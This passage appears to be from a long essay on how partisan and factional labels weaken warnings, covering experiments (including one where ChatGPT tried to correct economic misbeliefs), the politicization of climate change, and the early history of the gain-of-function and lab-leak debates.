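The closest thing to a direct test of how a hostile label affects an argument used a chatbot as the speaker. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, run in December 2025 and January 2026. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves.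 Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT in three rounds. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens, chosen at random. Agreement with the mistaken belief ran from 0 to 4.

| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in agreement | Loss of persuasive effect |
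|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 | – |
| AI systems can be biased, in no particular direction | About the same | None detected |
| Models like ChatGPT have training data that favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus the politics of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The label also made people less likely to change their minds completely. In the group given no information, 34.4% gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who read about both the training data and Altman.

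Labeling AI as biased against people's own side had a measurable effect, but a general caution that AI can be biased did not. The details about Altman may have added little, since a paragraph about training data was enough on its own and the 95% confidence intervals for the two losses, 9% to 35% and 16% to 40%, largely overlap.

DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true statements about Altman to link his company's product to the party each group opposed. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and they saw a picture of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and they saw a picture of him with Trump. The loss of persuasive effect did not differ significantly between the parties, and it was not significantly greater among strong partisans or people who especially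 distrusted the other side.

Some discount was reasonable, and nothing in the results shows that 28% was too much. The researchers had another language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative or more dismissive. People who had seen the strongest label wrote more and argued more, rather than giving up or dismissing the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison take this as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which partisans defend their side. It could equally be a sign of careful people questioning an adviser they distrust.

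The distrust extended beyond the conversation. Participants who saw the strongest label were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, by 0.20 standard deviations, and trusted chatbots in general slightly less, by 0.10. This is not very surprising, since the warning about training data concerned large language models in general and gave ChatGPT as an example.

Even so, the chatbot kept 72% of its persuasive effect under the strongest label, though a 28% loss is serious for a campaigner. The experiment involved one short conversation, one family of models and an online sample, and it measured beliefs straight afterwards. ChatGPT was also correcting beliefs about economics, where it could explain the reasoning in a few lines. Listeners have to rely more on the speaker's judgement when they hear a forecast of catastrophe, so the same label might weaken a forecast more, though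 nobody has shown this.

### Arguments that a leader rejects

Another experiment seems at first to contradict this one. In September 2021, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand surveyed more than 5,000 Americans on 24 policy issues. All were Republicans who had voted for Trump or Democrats who had voted for Biden. According to MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), participants saw their leader's position on an issue, an argument against that position, both, or neither. For instance, some Trump voters read that the CIA had found waterboarding a poor source of intelligence. Others read this and were also told that Trump supported waterboarding.

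In Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), arguments shifted people's opinions by a similar amount whether or not they knew that their party leader disagreed. This held across issues, demographic groups and kinds of party cue. The cues also affected opinions, but people seemed to treat them as separate evidence to weigh alongside the argument. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, repeated the analysis with further checks and got the same result.

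When the effects of an argument and a leader's position add together, people can seem to have ignored the argument. Suppose an argument raises support for a policy by 0.3 points and a leader's opposition lowers it by 0.3. A person who meets both ends up where they began, but would have ended 0.3 points lower without the argument. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand writes that arguments can still change minds "even if only a little bit at a time".

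The most likely explanation for the difference between this result and that of the chatbot experiment is that the party cues were attached to different things. Tappin's team told people that their leader rejected the conclusion, but did not attribute the argument to a partisan. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that the person making the argument was on the other side. If this explanation is right, a president who dismisses a warning weakens the arguments for it less than a critic who convinces listeners that the person giving it is on the other side. But the two experiments also differ in subject, length and format, and no one has yet tested both kinds of cue side by side. Tappin's team also gave the leader's position without the talking points that partisan media usually add, and those talking points might well have made the arguments less persuasive.

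### Scientists who show their colours

Scientists sometimes attach a political label to themselves, as the journal *Nature* did when it endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In a study published in 2023, Floyd Zhang told a random part of a sample of more than 4,000 Americans about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less. They were also much less likely to request the journal's articles on how well COVID-19 vaccines worked when he offered them, which is better evidence than a rating on a scale. Their trust in scientists in general fell as well. Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and the endorsement did little to change anyone's opinion of the candidates.

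This evidence suggests the endorsement did more harm than good, since it lost the journal readers during a pandemic and barely helped its candidate. But Zhang measured the effect of telling Trump supporters about the endorsement, and many would never have heard about it outside the experiment. The total harm depends on how many heard about it and whether they remembered it.

Individual scientists do something similar on a smaller scale. Among 97,737 American academics on Twitter between 2016 and 2022, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, found that 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate, immigration, redistribution or racial equality. Only 7% of other American users had. The researchers then asked a representative sample of 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts adapted from real ones. Compared with a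 politically neutral scientist, the others did worse on average:

| Scientist's posts | Credibility | Willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results. Within the averages, responses differed by party. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic scientists about equally and Republican ones lower. Republicans generally preferred a moderately Republican scientist to a neutral one, but had somewhat less confidence in the most conservative. The average penalty therefore depends on the audience's party, and a scientist who addresses only one party may lose no credibility.

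Participants rated short, invented profiles in which the scientist's politics were easy to spot. Someone reading a scientist's warning in a newspaper may never see that scientist's posts. But journalists, who decide which scientists appear in newspapers, also reacted to the politics. Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 135 journalists, who rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and Democratic scientists 5% less credible, though the 5% difference could be due to chance. Many of these journalists were liberals, and the conservatives were about as biased in the other direction.

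In a 2017 experiment, John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from plain information to a call for a particular policy. The scientist lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the statements.

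Scientists who advocate policies can lose credibility even if they stay away from parties, because some subjects are already associated with a party. In a task with economists, Alabrese and colleagues found that merely posting research on a politically charged topic lowered credibility among Republicans when the research went against their politics. Keeping to one's own field may help. Kotcher's scientist did so, and the 128 scientists whom Alabrese and colleagues consulted thought opinions within one's expertise more acceptable than opinions outside it. But Kotcher's climate scientist may have escaped harm partly because people already expected him to favour carbon limits, so his saying so told them little.

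Partisan sources also caused problems when researchers working with health authorities during the pandemic asked them to promote vaccination. According to *Endorsements vs. information*, partisan endorsers often lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, and Trump's endorsement divided Republicans and Democrats. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often helped and rarely had that effect.

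### What people infer from agreement

Listeners might trust a whole field more than a single scientist, who can look partisan. Campaigners often tell the public that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, pointed out that such a number is also evidence about the scientists. Near-unanimity could mean that skilled people have converged on the truth, or that the field punishes dissent.

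In one experiment, a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans was asked to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed, and to report at each level what they believed about the climate and about the scientists. Among the 847 people who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief in human-caused climate change by 0.24 points on a scale of 0 to 100. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. Going from an even split to 99% agreement adds about 12 points of belief, 7 of perceived skill and 5 of perceived bias.

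Individual reactions varied widely around the averages. When the imagined consensus rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants became less convinced of climate change. Participants whose opinion of the scientists' skill rose with each increase in consensus tended to become more convinced, and this change in opinion predicted their reactions better than demographics did. In this sample, opinions about the scientists accounted for about 45% of the total effect of consensus on belief. That share was 40% in another of the team's samples and only 9% in a third, so its size is very uncertain. The estimates also come from a statistical model of correlations between people's answers, because the researchers could not randomly assign opinions about scientists.

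A paragraph on the long history of climate science raised belief in human-caused climate change by about 2.4 points beyond the effect of consensus. A paragraph on the institutional checks against bias had a less certain effect on belief, and neither paragraph did much to reduce perceived bias. This is a problem for people with a factional label, because such a label usually implies bias rather than incompetence. In a small field such as AI safety, where many members know one another, it is even easier to see agreement as collusion.

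### Disliking the remedy

A political label can also apply to the proposed remedy. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, who coined the term solution aversion, tested it in experiments published in 2014. In one, all participants read the same scientific statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the century, but the remedy presented with it varied. When the remedy was regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it was free-market innovation in green technology, 55% did. Democrats' belief did not depend on the remedy.

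This effect is not limited to conservatives. In another experiment, the problem was violent home break-ins and the remedy was either looser or tighter gun control. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the number of break-ins when the remedy was looser laws.

A difference of 33 percentage points is very large for so small a change in wording, and it would be rash to expect one as large elsewhere. The cause is also somewhat uncertain. A Republican who reads about a carbon tax may conclude that a liberal wrote the text and discount the temperature figure for that reason. The remedy would then have reduced belief in the figure by making readers distrust its source. To rule this out, the text would need a named author whose politics stayed the same in every version.

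*Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, reports an experiment with 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in England. Participants assessed the same study of climate change, but some first read about geoengineering, the deliberate use of technology to counteract warming, and others read about tighter limits on emissions. People with opposing values disagreed less about whether the study was valid if they had read about geoengineering. This supports Campbell and Kay's idea with another remedy and a larger sample, though Kahan's team attribute the result to the cultural meaning of the remedy, which is again hard to separate from a label.

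In another experiment, respondents judged information about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, from a source in their own party or the other one. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports that a source from their own party raised Republicans' trust in the messenger from 3.04 to 4.07 out of 10 and their support for the technology from 3.48 to 3.85. Democrats' trust rose by 1.26 points and their support by 0.41. In both parties, support rose only about a third as much as trust.

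### How to test "effective altruist" and "doomer"

None of these experiments used the words "effective altruist" or "doomer". Both are less familiar to most people than the name of a party, and "doomer" describes the warning as well as the person, so one can't assume the same results would hold for them. Testing these labels directly would be fairly cheap.

All participants would read the same short warning that advanced AI could escape human control, with the same evidence. In the signed versions, the author would be described as an AI researcher, with either no further detail or one of five, assigned at random: the researcher is an effective altruist, someone whom critics call a doomer, an active Democrat, an active Republican, or a member of a hiking club. The hiking club version would test whether any irrelevant detail lowers belief. A separate group would read the warning unsigned and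 guess who wrote it, because if readers already suspect the author is an effective altruist, adding that label will do little to lower their belief further.

Many participants won't know what effective altruism is. Half of those who read that name should also get a one-sentence definition, or the experiment may measure only how people react to an unfamiliar phrase. Participants would rate how strongly they believe in the danger before and after reading, then rate the author's expertise and honesty and their own support for compulsory safety tests. Separate ratings would show whether a label reduces belief in the warning, trust in the author or support for the tests.

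The samples would have to be fairly large. If beliefs on a scale of 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, an experimenter needs about 610 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point discount. Detecting a 4-point difference between the discounts that Republicans and Democrats apply takes about four times as many people in total. Student samples like Cohen's would be too small for this.

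The most informative addition would be a second message in which the same authors say they have looked into the danger and found it small. Readers who think effective altruists are honest but alarmist should find this message unusually convincing, because alarmists seldom call a danger small. Readers who dislike effective altruists or think them dishonest would discount both the reassurance and the warning.

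## Case history: climate change

A factional label takes effect within minutes in an experiment, but the same process took about twenty years on climate change. Pollsters surveyed Americans for much of that time, so researchers can check when each party's supporters changed their minds and what had happened just before.

### Before the parties split

In June 1988, during a heatwave, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% confident that the recent warming was a real trend. Dunlap and Brulle (2020), in *Sources and Amplifiers of Climate Change Denial*, credit his testimony with putting climate change on the national agenda. Climate change was not yet a Democratic issue. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president that year, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1992 he signed the United Nations climate convention,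 and the Senate approved it with little opposition. Republicans also had an environmental tradition to draw on, which Dunlap, in *Climate-Change Views*, illustrates with Theodore Roosevelt's national parks and the environmental laws Richard Nixon signed.

The 1992 convention required no binding cuts in emissions. In December 1997, negotiators met in Kyoto to seek binding cuts for rich countries, so heeding the warning now had an economic cost. Opposition was bipartisan at first. That July, senators had voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. But the best-known American advocate of a deal was the Democratic vice president, Al Gore, who flew to Kyoto to help rescue the talks. Business groups paid for a large advertising campaign against the treaty. Surveys before and after that autumn's debate found that average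 opinion had hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved apart. President Bill Clinton never sent the treaty to the Senate, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

### Organised doubt and the names that went with it

Oil, coal and car companies, among others, formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions. The coalition publicly stressed the uncertainty of the science, but its own technical advisers wrote privately in 1995 that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect "is well established and cannot be denied". Three years later, a group working with the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, drafted a plan that defined victory as getting average citizens to recognise "uncertainties in climate science".

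The pollster Frank Luntz gave Republican politicians similar advice in a 2002 memo. He warned that voters would change their views if they believed the science was settled, and told his clients to keep "the lack of scientific certainty" at the centre of the debate. He also preferred "climate change" to "global warming", because it sounded less frightening. In 2019 he told senators that he had been wrong and asked people to stop using the memo.

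Opponents also had names for the people giving the warning. "Alarmist" is a charge of poor judgement, which one can test by comparing old forecasts with later temperatures. "Watermelon" (green on the outside, red on the inside) implies that environmentalists are secretly socialists who want an excuse to run the economy. The British writer James Delingpole used it as a book title in 2011. Some campaigners blame capitalism for climate change, and carbon taxes extend the power of the state, so the name can also trigger solution aversion. But none of this affects how much heat carbon dioxide traps. People who accepted the warning called their opponents "deniers", a name many sceptics resent because it recalls Holocaust denial.

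### Thirty years of one question

Gallup has asked Americans since 1997 when the effects of global warming will begin. The table gives the percentage in each party who said the effects had already begun. The figures for 1997 and 2008 come from Gallup (2008), and those for 2026 come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, which reports a poll from March of that year. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) analysed ten Gallup polls from the years between.

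| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 47% | 46% | 1 (Republicans higher) |
| 2001 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| 2008 | 41% | 76% | 35 |
| 2010 | 29% | 70% | 41 |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 |

Most of the early change in opinion was among Democrats. Between 1997 and 2008, belief in climate change rose by 30 points among Democrats and fell by 6 among Republicans. Belief among Republicans then fell 12 points in two years, and in 2026 it was almost exactly where it had been in 2010. Each figure comes from only a few hundred people, so differences of a few points may be chance. The members of each party have also changed. If a Democrat who doubts climate change becomes a Republican, the gap between the parties widens without anyone changing their mind about the climate.

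Republicans' trust in news coverage of global warming fell before their belief in warming fell much. The share of Republicans who thought the news exaggerated global warming rose from 34% in 1997 to 59% in 2008 and 71% in 2026. Among Democrats, it fell from 23% to 18% and then 3% over the same years. Of the poll questions, this one comes closest to measuring a source discount, although someone can believe that warming has begun and still think that journalists exaggerate it.

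The parties also disagree about the cause. In 2001, 52% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats blamed human pollution for rising temperatures. By 2026, the figures were 28% and 90%. A second pollster, Pew, found a similar split over the remedy. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 31% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats wanted more federal action, and that the gap had not been below 51 points in the decade Pew had asked the question.

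### Did industry do it?

The industry documents leave little doubt about the intention, and the message did reach newspapers. The sociologist Rachel Wetts took a random sample of 1,768 press releases about climate change from businesses, government bodies and campaign groups, and used plagiarism-detection software to find which ones appeared in major newspapers. Statements against climate action got more coverage, according to Climate Social Science Network's *Anti-climate action statements get more visibility in news coverage, study finds* (2020).

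The timing fits less well. The Global Climate Coalition had been operating for eight years by 1997, when Republicans were still as likely as Democrats to say that warming had begun. Stecula and Merkley (2019), in *Framing Climate Change*, examined coverage from 1988 to 2014 in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and the Associated Press. They found that the coverage came to emphasize scientific uncertainty and the economic cost of action less over the period, while the parties moved apart.

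In a debate published by the Breakthrough Institute, Merkley and Stecula argued that there was little evidence that the misinformation campaign had directly reached or influenced the public. George Marshall, founder of the charity Climate Outreach, replied that oil companies and libertarian think tanks had prepared the ground with their arguments, and that a confident performer with a good story will beat a nervous scientist with caveats. He has a point, because a voter who has never read an oil company's press release may still hear its arguments from a talk-radio host or a senator. Industry probably supplied much of the material for Republican doubt, but that doesn't explain why Republicans took it up so much more readily than Democrats, or why Democrats moved so far the other way.

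### Whose cues?

Party cues explain those facts better. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013), by the political scientist Deborah Guber, grouped partisans by how well they thought they understood global warming. The parties differed only among people who had acquired some information and, with it, some familiarity with what political leaders were saying. McCright and Dunlap found that education and self-reported understanding were associated with greater belief and concern among Democrats, but had a weaker or even opposite effect among Republicans. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution, which politicians discuss much less. If ignorance or a general dislike of science were the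 cause, the best-informed conservatives should not be the most doubtful.

These studies don't settle which party's leaders mattered more. The case that Republican leaders mattered more rests mainly on 2008 to 2010. The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax* (2016) notes that John McCain and Barack Obama held nearly identical positions on climate in the 2008 election. In Axios (2018), Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale says Republican belief in climate change peaked during McCain's campaign and fell 14% by 2010. During that period, Republicans in Congress fought Obama's plan to limit emissions, and only eight House Republicans voted for it in June 2009.

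Merkley and Stecula argue that Republican voters were reacting against Democratic leaders. In a 2018 study, they analysed coverage since the 1980s in high-circulation newspapers, on the ABC, CBS and NBC networks and on Fox News. In their summary for The Conversation, *An Inconvenient Truth About An Inconvenient Truth*, they report that politicians became increasingly common in the coverage. Democrats appeared more often than Republicans and consistently favoured climate action. Republican messages had no clear direction until Obama's presidency, and only a small fraction of them explicitly denied the scientific consensus. Chinn, Hart and Soroka (2020), in *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017*, also found more politicians and fewer scientists in newspaper stories over time.

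Gore was the most prominent of these Democrats. His documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, and he won a share of the Nobel Peace Prize the following year. He appeared in 48% of Fox News's climate stories in 2006 and 57% in 2007, compared with 13% and 17% of newspaper stories. James Inhofe, a Republican senator and leading denier of climate change, appeared in none of Fox's climate stories in 2006 and 1% in 2007. Fox viewers were therefore much more likely than newspaper readers to encounter the warning alongside a politician they probably disliked. However, Fox is a conservative broadcaster and chose to feature Gore, so the cue came partly from Fox and the two explanations overlap.

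Gore's effect on opinion is disputed. The blogger Joe Romm denied that Gore had contributed to polarization. The Breakthrough Institute's *How “An Inconvenient Truth” Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014) points out in reply that Gallup and Pew both recorded a wider partisan gap two years after the film. But the gap could have widened because Gore persuaded Democrats, because he repelled Republicans, or both. The Republican peak that Leiserowitz describes also came two years after the film. Gore may have damaged Republicans' trust in the coverage more than their belief in warming.

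### What a time series can establish

Merkley and Stecula tested the idea statistically in *Party Cues in the News* (2020, in print 2021). They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annually from 1986 to 2014. They used automated content analysis to track possible causes of scepticism in the news over the same periods. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans.

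A series like this can establish the order of events. If scepticism usually rises just after Democrats have been prominent in the news, and seldom before, it is unlikely to have caused their prominence. The series can also show that an explanation gets the timing wrong, as the industry account partly does. But two things that both grow over twenty years will be correlated even if neither affects the other, so researchers have to look at movements around the trend. The data here have at most 56 quarterly or 29 yearly points, and far fewer turning points.

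The biggest problem is that several possible causes occurred at the same time. Between 2008 and 2010, the United States had a deep recession, a new Democratic president, a major climate bill, a revolt on the Republican right and a scandal over climate scientists' emails. The climate bill put Democrats in the news, but it also gave Republican leaders something to attack and reminded voters of the cost. No statistical method can reliably divide a 12-point fall among so many causes when the fall happened only once.

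For this reason, Merkley and Stecula added an experiment that gave party cues to about 3,000 Americans recruited online. They take its results, together with the time series, as evidence that people react against the other party's leaders. An experiment on presidential speeches by Afrouzi and colleagues points the other way, since hearing Obama deliver a clip did not make Republicans discount it. But that experiment used one clip on immigration, and hearing Gore on climate change for years may have a different effect. There is good evidence that party cues in general affect opinion. The claim that Democratic cues had a larger effect than Republican ones is plausible but much less well supported.

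### The same gas in other countries

In 2018, the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues reported surveys from 25 countries and found that the link between political ideology and climate scepticism was stronger and more consistent in the United States than in the other 24, most of which showed only a weak link. If something about the danger itself made conservatives doubt it, they should doubt it in most countries, because carbon dioxide traps heat in the same way everywhere.

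Canada is a useful comparison because it is a large oil producer next door to the United States. Denial there is low and declining, according to the Canadian magazine Policy Options, although conservatives are still more likely than liberals to doubt that humans cause climate change. Canadians do associate the subject with a way of life; in research the magazine describes, people pictured conservatives driving big diesel trucks and tearing up forest trails for fun. Such stereotypes can evidently coexist with fairly broad belief in the warning.

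In Britain, the Conservative prime minister Margaret Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, warned publicly about climate change in the late 1980s. In 2008 the House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act, which legally required deep cuts in emissions, by 463 votes to 3. British conservatives had at least as much reason as American ones to dislike regulation, but their leaders supported the law. That agreement has since weakened, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised to repeal the Act, mainly because of its cost. Party politics within a country can therefore change even when the overall scientific conclusion does not.

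The comparison between countries makes it hard to blame the American split on the content of the warning. It can't completely isolate the effect of party cues, because countries also differ in their media, their electoral systems and the strength of their fossil-fuel industries.

### The stolen emails

In November 2009, a few weeks before a climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than 1,000 emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. The unit maintained one of the main records of global temperature. Critics called the affair "Climategate" and seized on a 1999 message in which its director, Phil Jones, mentioned using a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline".

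The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings, not in the temperature of the planet. Scientists use tree rings, among other things, to estimate temperatures from before thermometers existed, but after about 1960 some of the tree-ring data showed cooling while thermometers showed warming. For a graph on the cover of a report, Jones had replaced the recent tree-ring data with thermometer readings. Other emails were more embarrassing. Jones had asked colleagues to delete messages about a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research without prescribing policy, and had talked of keeping papers he thought poor out of one of its reports.

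A parliamentary committee, two panels set up by the university and several American bodies investigated, and none found that the scientists had fabricated data. The most detailed British inquiry, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, concluded in 2010 that their "rigour and honesty as scientists are not in doubt". It also criticised them for "failing to display the proper degree of openness" and called the graph misleading because Jones had not explained what he had done.

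The critics therefore had some reason for distrust, since scientists who resist requests for their data give outsiders a reason to trust them less. Their mistake was to extend that distrust to the whole body of evidence. The listener from earlier, who starts at 10%, should be about 88% sure after hearing the same warning from three independent, careful sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If one source turns out to be worthless, the estimate should fall only to 64%. Real temperature records are not fully independent, since they share many weather stations, but American and Japanese agencies had produced their own analyses and found similar warming.

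Outsiders could also check the result. Muir Russell's team downloaded public weather-station data, wrote its own computer code and reproduced the warming trend within two days. Richard Muller, a physicist who had doubted the existing temperature records, built a new one, partly funded by a foundation of the industrialist Charles Koch, a prominent opponent of climate regulation. In 2011 his team reported nearly the same warming as the earlier records. After these checks, the evidence for warming depended very little on the private conduct of a few people in East Anglia.

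Leiserowitz and colleagues compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010 and concluded that the scandal had reduced both belief in global warming and trust in scientists. Trust fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values, who already had the most reason to welcome the news.

### How the forecasts turned out

Climate scientists' public forecasts now go back far enough to be checked. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with those temperatures, four had predicted too much warming, and three too little. A forecast can also go wrong because its author misjudged how much greenhouse gas people would emit, which depends on economics and politics. After the researchers allowed for this, 14 of the 17 projections matched the observed warming.

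Hansen's 1988 projection was among those that overestimated warming. His middle scenario gave about 50% more warming than occurred, mostly because he had assumed faster growth in greenhouse gases. In 2007 an English judge, ruling on whether schools could show Gore's film, called it broadly accurate but identified nine errors. In 2009 Gore also publicised an estimate that the Arctic Ocean could lose nearly all its summer ice within five to seven years, which did not happen. "Alarmist" was therefore a fair description of some claims, but not of the field, because its errors were not nearly all on the high side. The planet kept warming, and 2024 was about 1.55°C hotter than the late nineteenth century.

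The label is still in use after the test. In May 2026, for the film's twentieth anniversary, a Washington Examiner columnist called it "a hoax in hindsight" in *An Inconvenient Truth at 20* and recalled interviewing two sceptical scientists about it in 2006.

The oil industry's own forecasts give the clearest comparison. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues (2023) collected the global warming projections that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate, depending on the test, and on average they predicted warming of 0.2 degrees Celsius per decade. They were about as accurate as the forecasts of academic and government researchers, who were called watermelons when the Exxon scientists were not.

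## Case history: dangerous pathogen research and the pandemic

By 2021, many Americans associated the idea that a laboratory could start a pandemic with Donald Trump's party, and the people who discounted it were mostly scientists and liberals. This reversed the pattern on climate change, where the warning acquired a Democratic label and mainly Republicans discounted it. In the ten years before 2021, groups of scientists had argued with each other about the risk from laboratories, and neither party had taken much interest.

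### A quarrel among scientists

In 2011, two teams of virologists prepared papers on a lethal bird flu virus they had altered in ways that might let it spread among people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work to prepare for a flu pandemic. Other scientists feared that someone might use the papers as instructions. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts how a federal advisory board first wanted the journals to omit some details, then voted in early 2012 for full publication. One member, the virologist Michael Imperiale, found the public-health argument compelling, but at the airport afterwards he wondered what would happen if something went wrong.

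Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, became a leading critic of such experiments. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued that research which endangers human life needs a humanitarian benefit to justify it, and that safer studies could provide much of the same knowledge. They also estimated the danger from past infections among laboratory workers. At two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years, the chance that ten laboratories working for ten years will have at least one infection is

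1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

One infected worker might not start an outbreak, but could if the virus spreads easily. Some prominent virologists replied that Lipsitch had misread the infection data and overstated the risk. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the bird flu teams, said the work had already shown that countries should stockpile vaccines against the virus.

Several accidents in the summer of 2014 strengthened the critics' case. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) potentially exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax and shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storage room on the NIH campus. That July, the Cambridge Working Group (2014), which Lipsitch had helped to organise, wrote that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories. It wanted a proper assessment of risks and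 benefits before anyone created more potential pandemic viruses. A rival group, Scientists for Science, objected that such an assessment is difficult because the benefits of research are often unexpected and slow to appear, as CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* reported. Each group collected hundreds of signatures.

On a virology podcast, the microbiologist Dickson Despommier wondered whether the Cambridge group was "a reactionary rightist group" and compared its attitude to McCarthyism. The label didn't catch on, probably because the members were well-known academics and because a Democratic president soon gave them much of what they wanted. In October 2014 the U.S. government paused new funding for certain gain-of-function studies of influenza and of the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Lipsitch called this "really excellent news" in Scientific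 American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Trump's first administration lifted the pause in 2017 and had a committee review the riskiest proposals instead. Anyone who knew only the party positions of 2025 would guess that a Republican administration had imposed the pause and a Democratic one had lifted it.

Neither side liked the results. The pause held up flu projects that officials later judged to be low-risk. Seema Lakdawala, a flu researcher, told Undark that her university's biosafety officers brought the police to her laboratory to confiscate weakened viruses, and that the university eventually acknowledged the viruses weren't dangerous. Critics complained that the new committee reviewed only a handful of experiments and let nearly all of them go ahead unchanged (Britschgi, 2025, *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*).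 People made these ordinary complaints about regulation without reference to party.

### How the lab-leak hypothesis got its label

The first known cases of COVID-19 were in Wuhan, a Chinese city whose Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses, partly with NIH money. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in the medical journal *The Lancet* that cited analyses of the virus's genome and condemned all suggestions of an unnatural origin as "conspiracy theories". The label covered several different claims. Genome analysis might show that nobody had designed the virus as a weapon, but still leave open whether a laboratory worker had caught a natural virus from a bat sample.

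Peter Daszak, who drafted the statement, ran EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had passed NIH money to the Wuhan institute. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained his emails through public-records requests. One of them, which the group published in *A Statement in support of the scientists, public health and medical professionals* (2021), contains a complaint about rumours aimed at scientists "with whom we've collaborated for many years". According to the group's *EcoHealth Alliance orchestrated key scientists’ statement on “natural origin” of SARS-CoV-2*, he wanted readers to see "simply a letter from leading scientists" and to avoid "the appearance of a political statement". The published statement listed no competing interests, and *The Lancet* did not print a fuller disclosure from Daszak until June 2021.

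The drafter's personal stake doesn't make the statement false, but it does affect how much weight the 27 signatures deserve. Few of the signers had seen anything from inside the Wuhan laboratories, and all of them were endorsing one man's draft. A reader who knew this could reasonably have treated the statement as the judgement of one person with a lot to lose.

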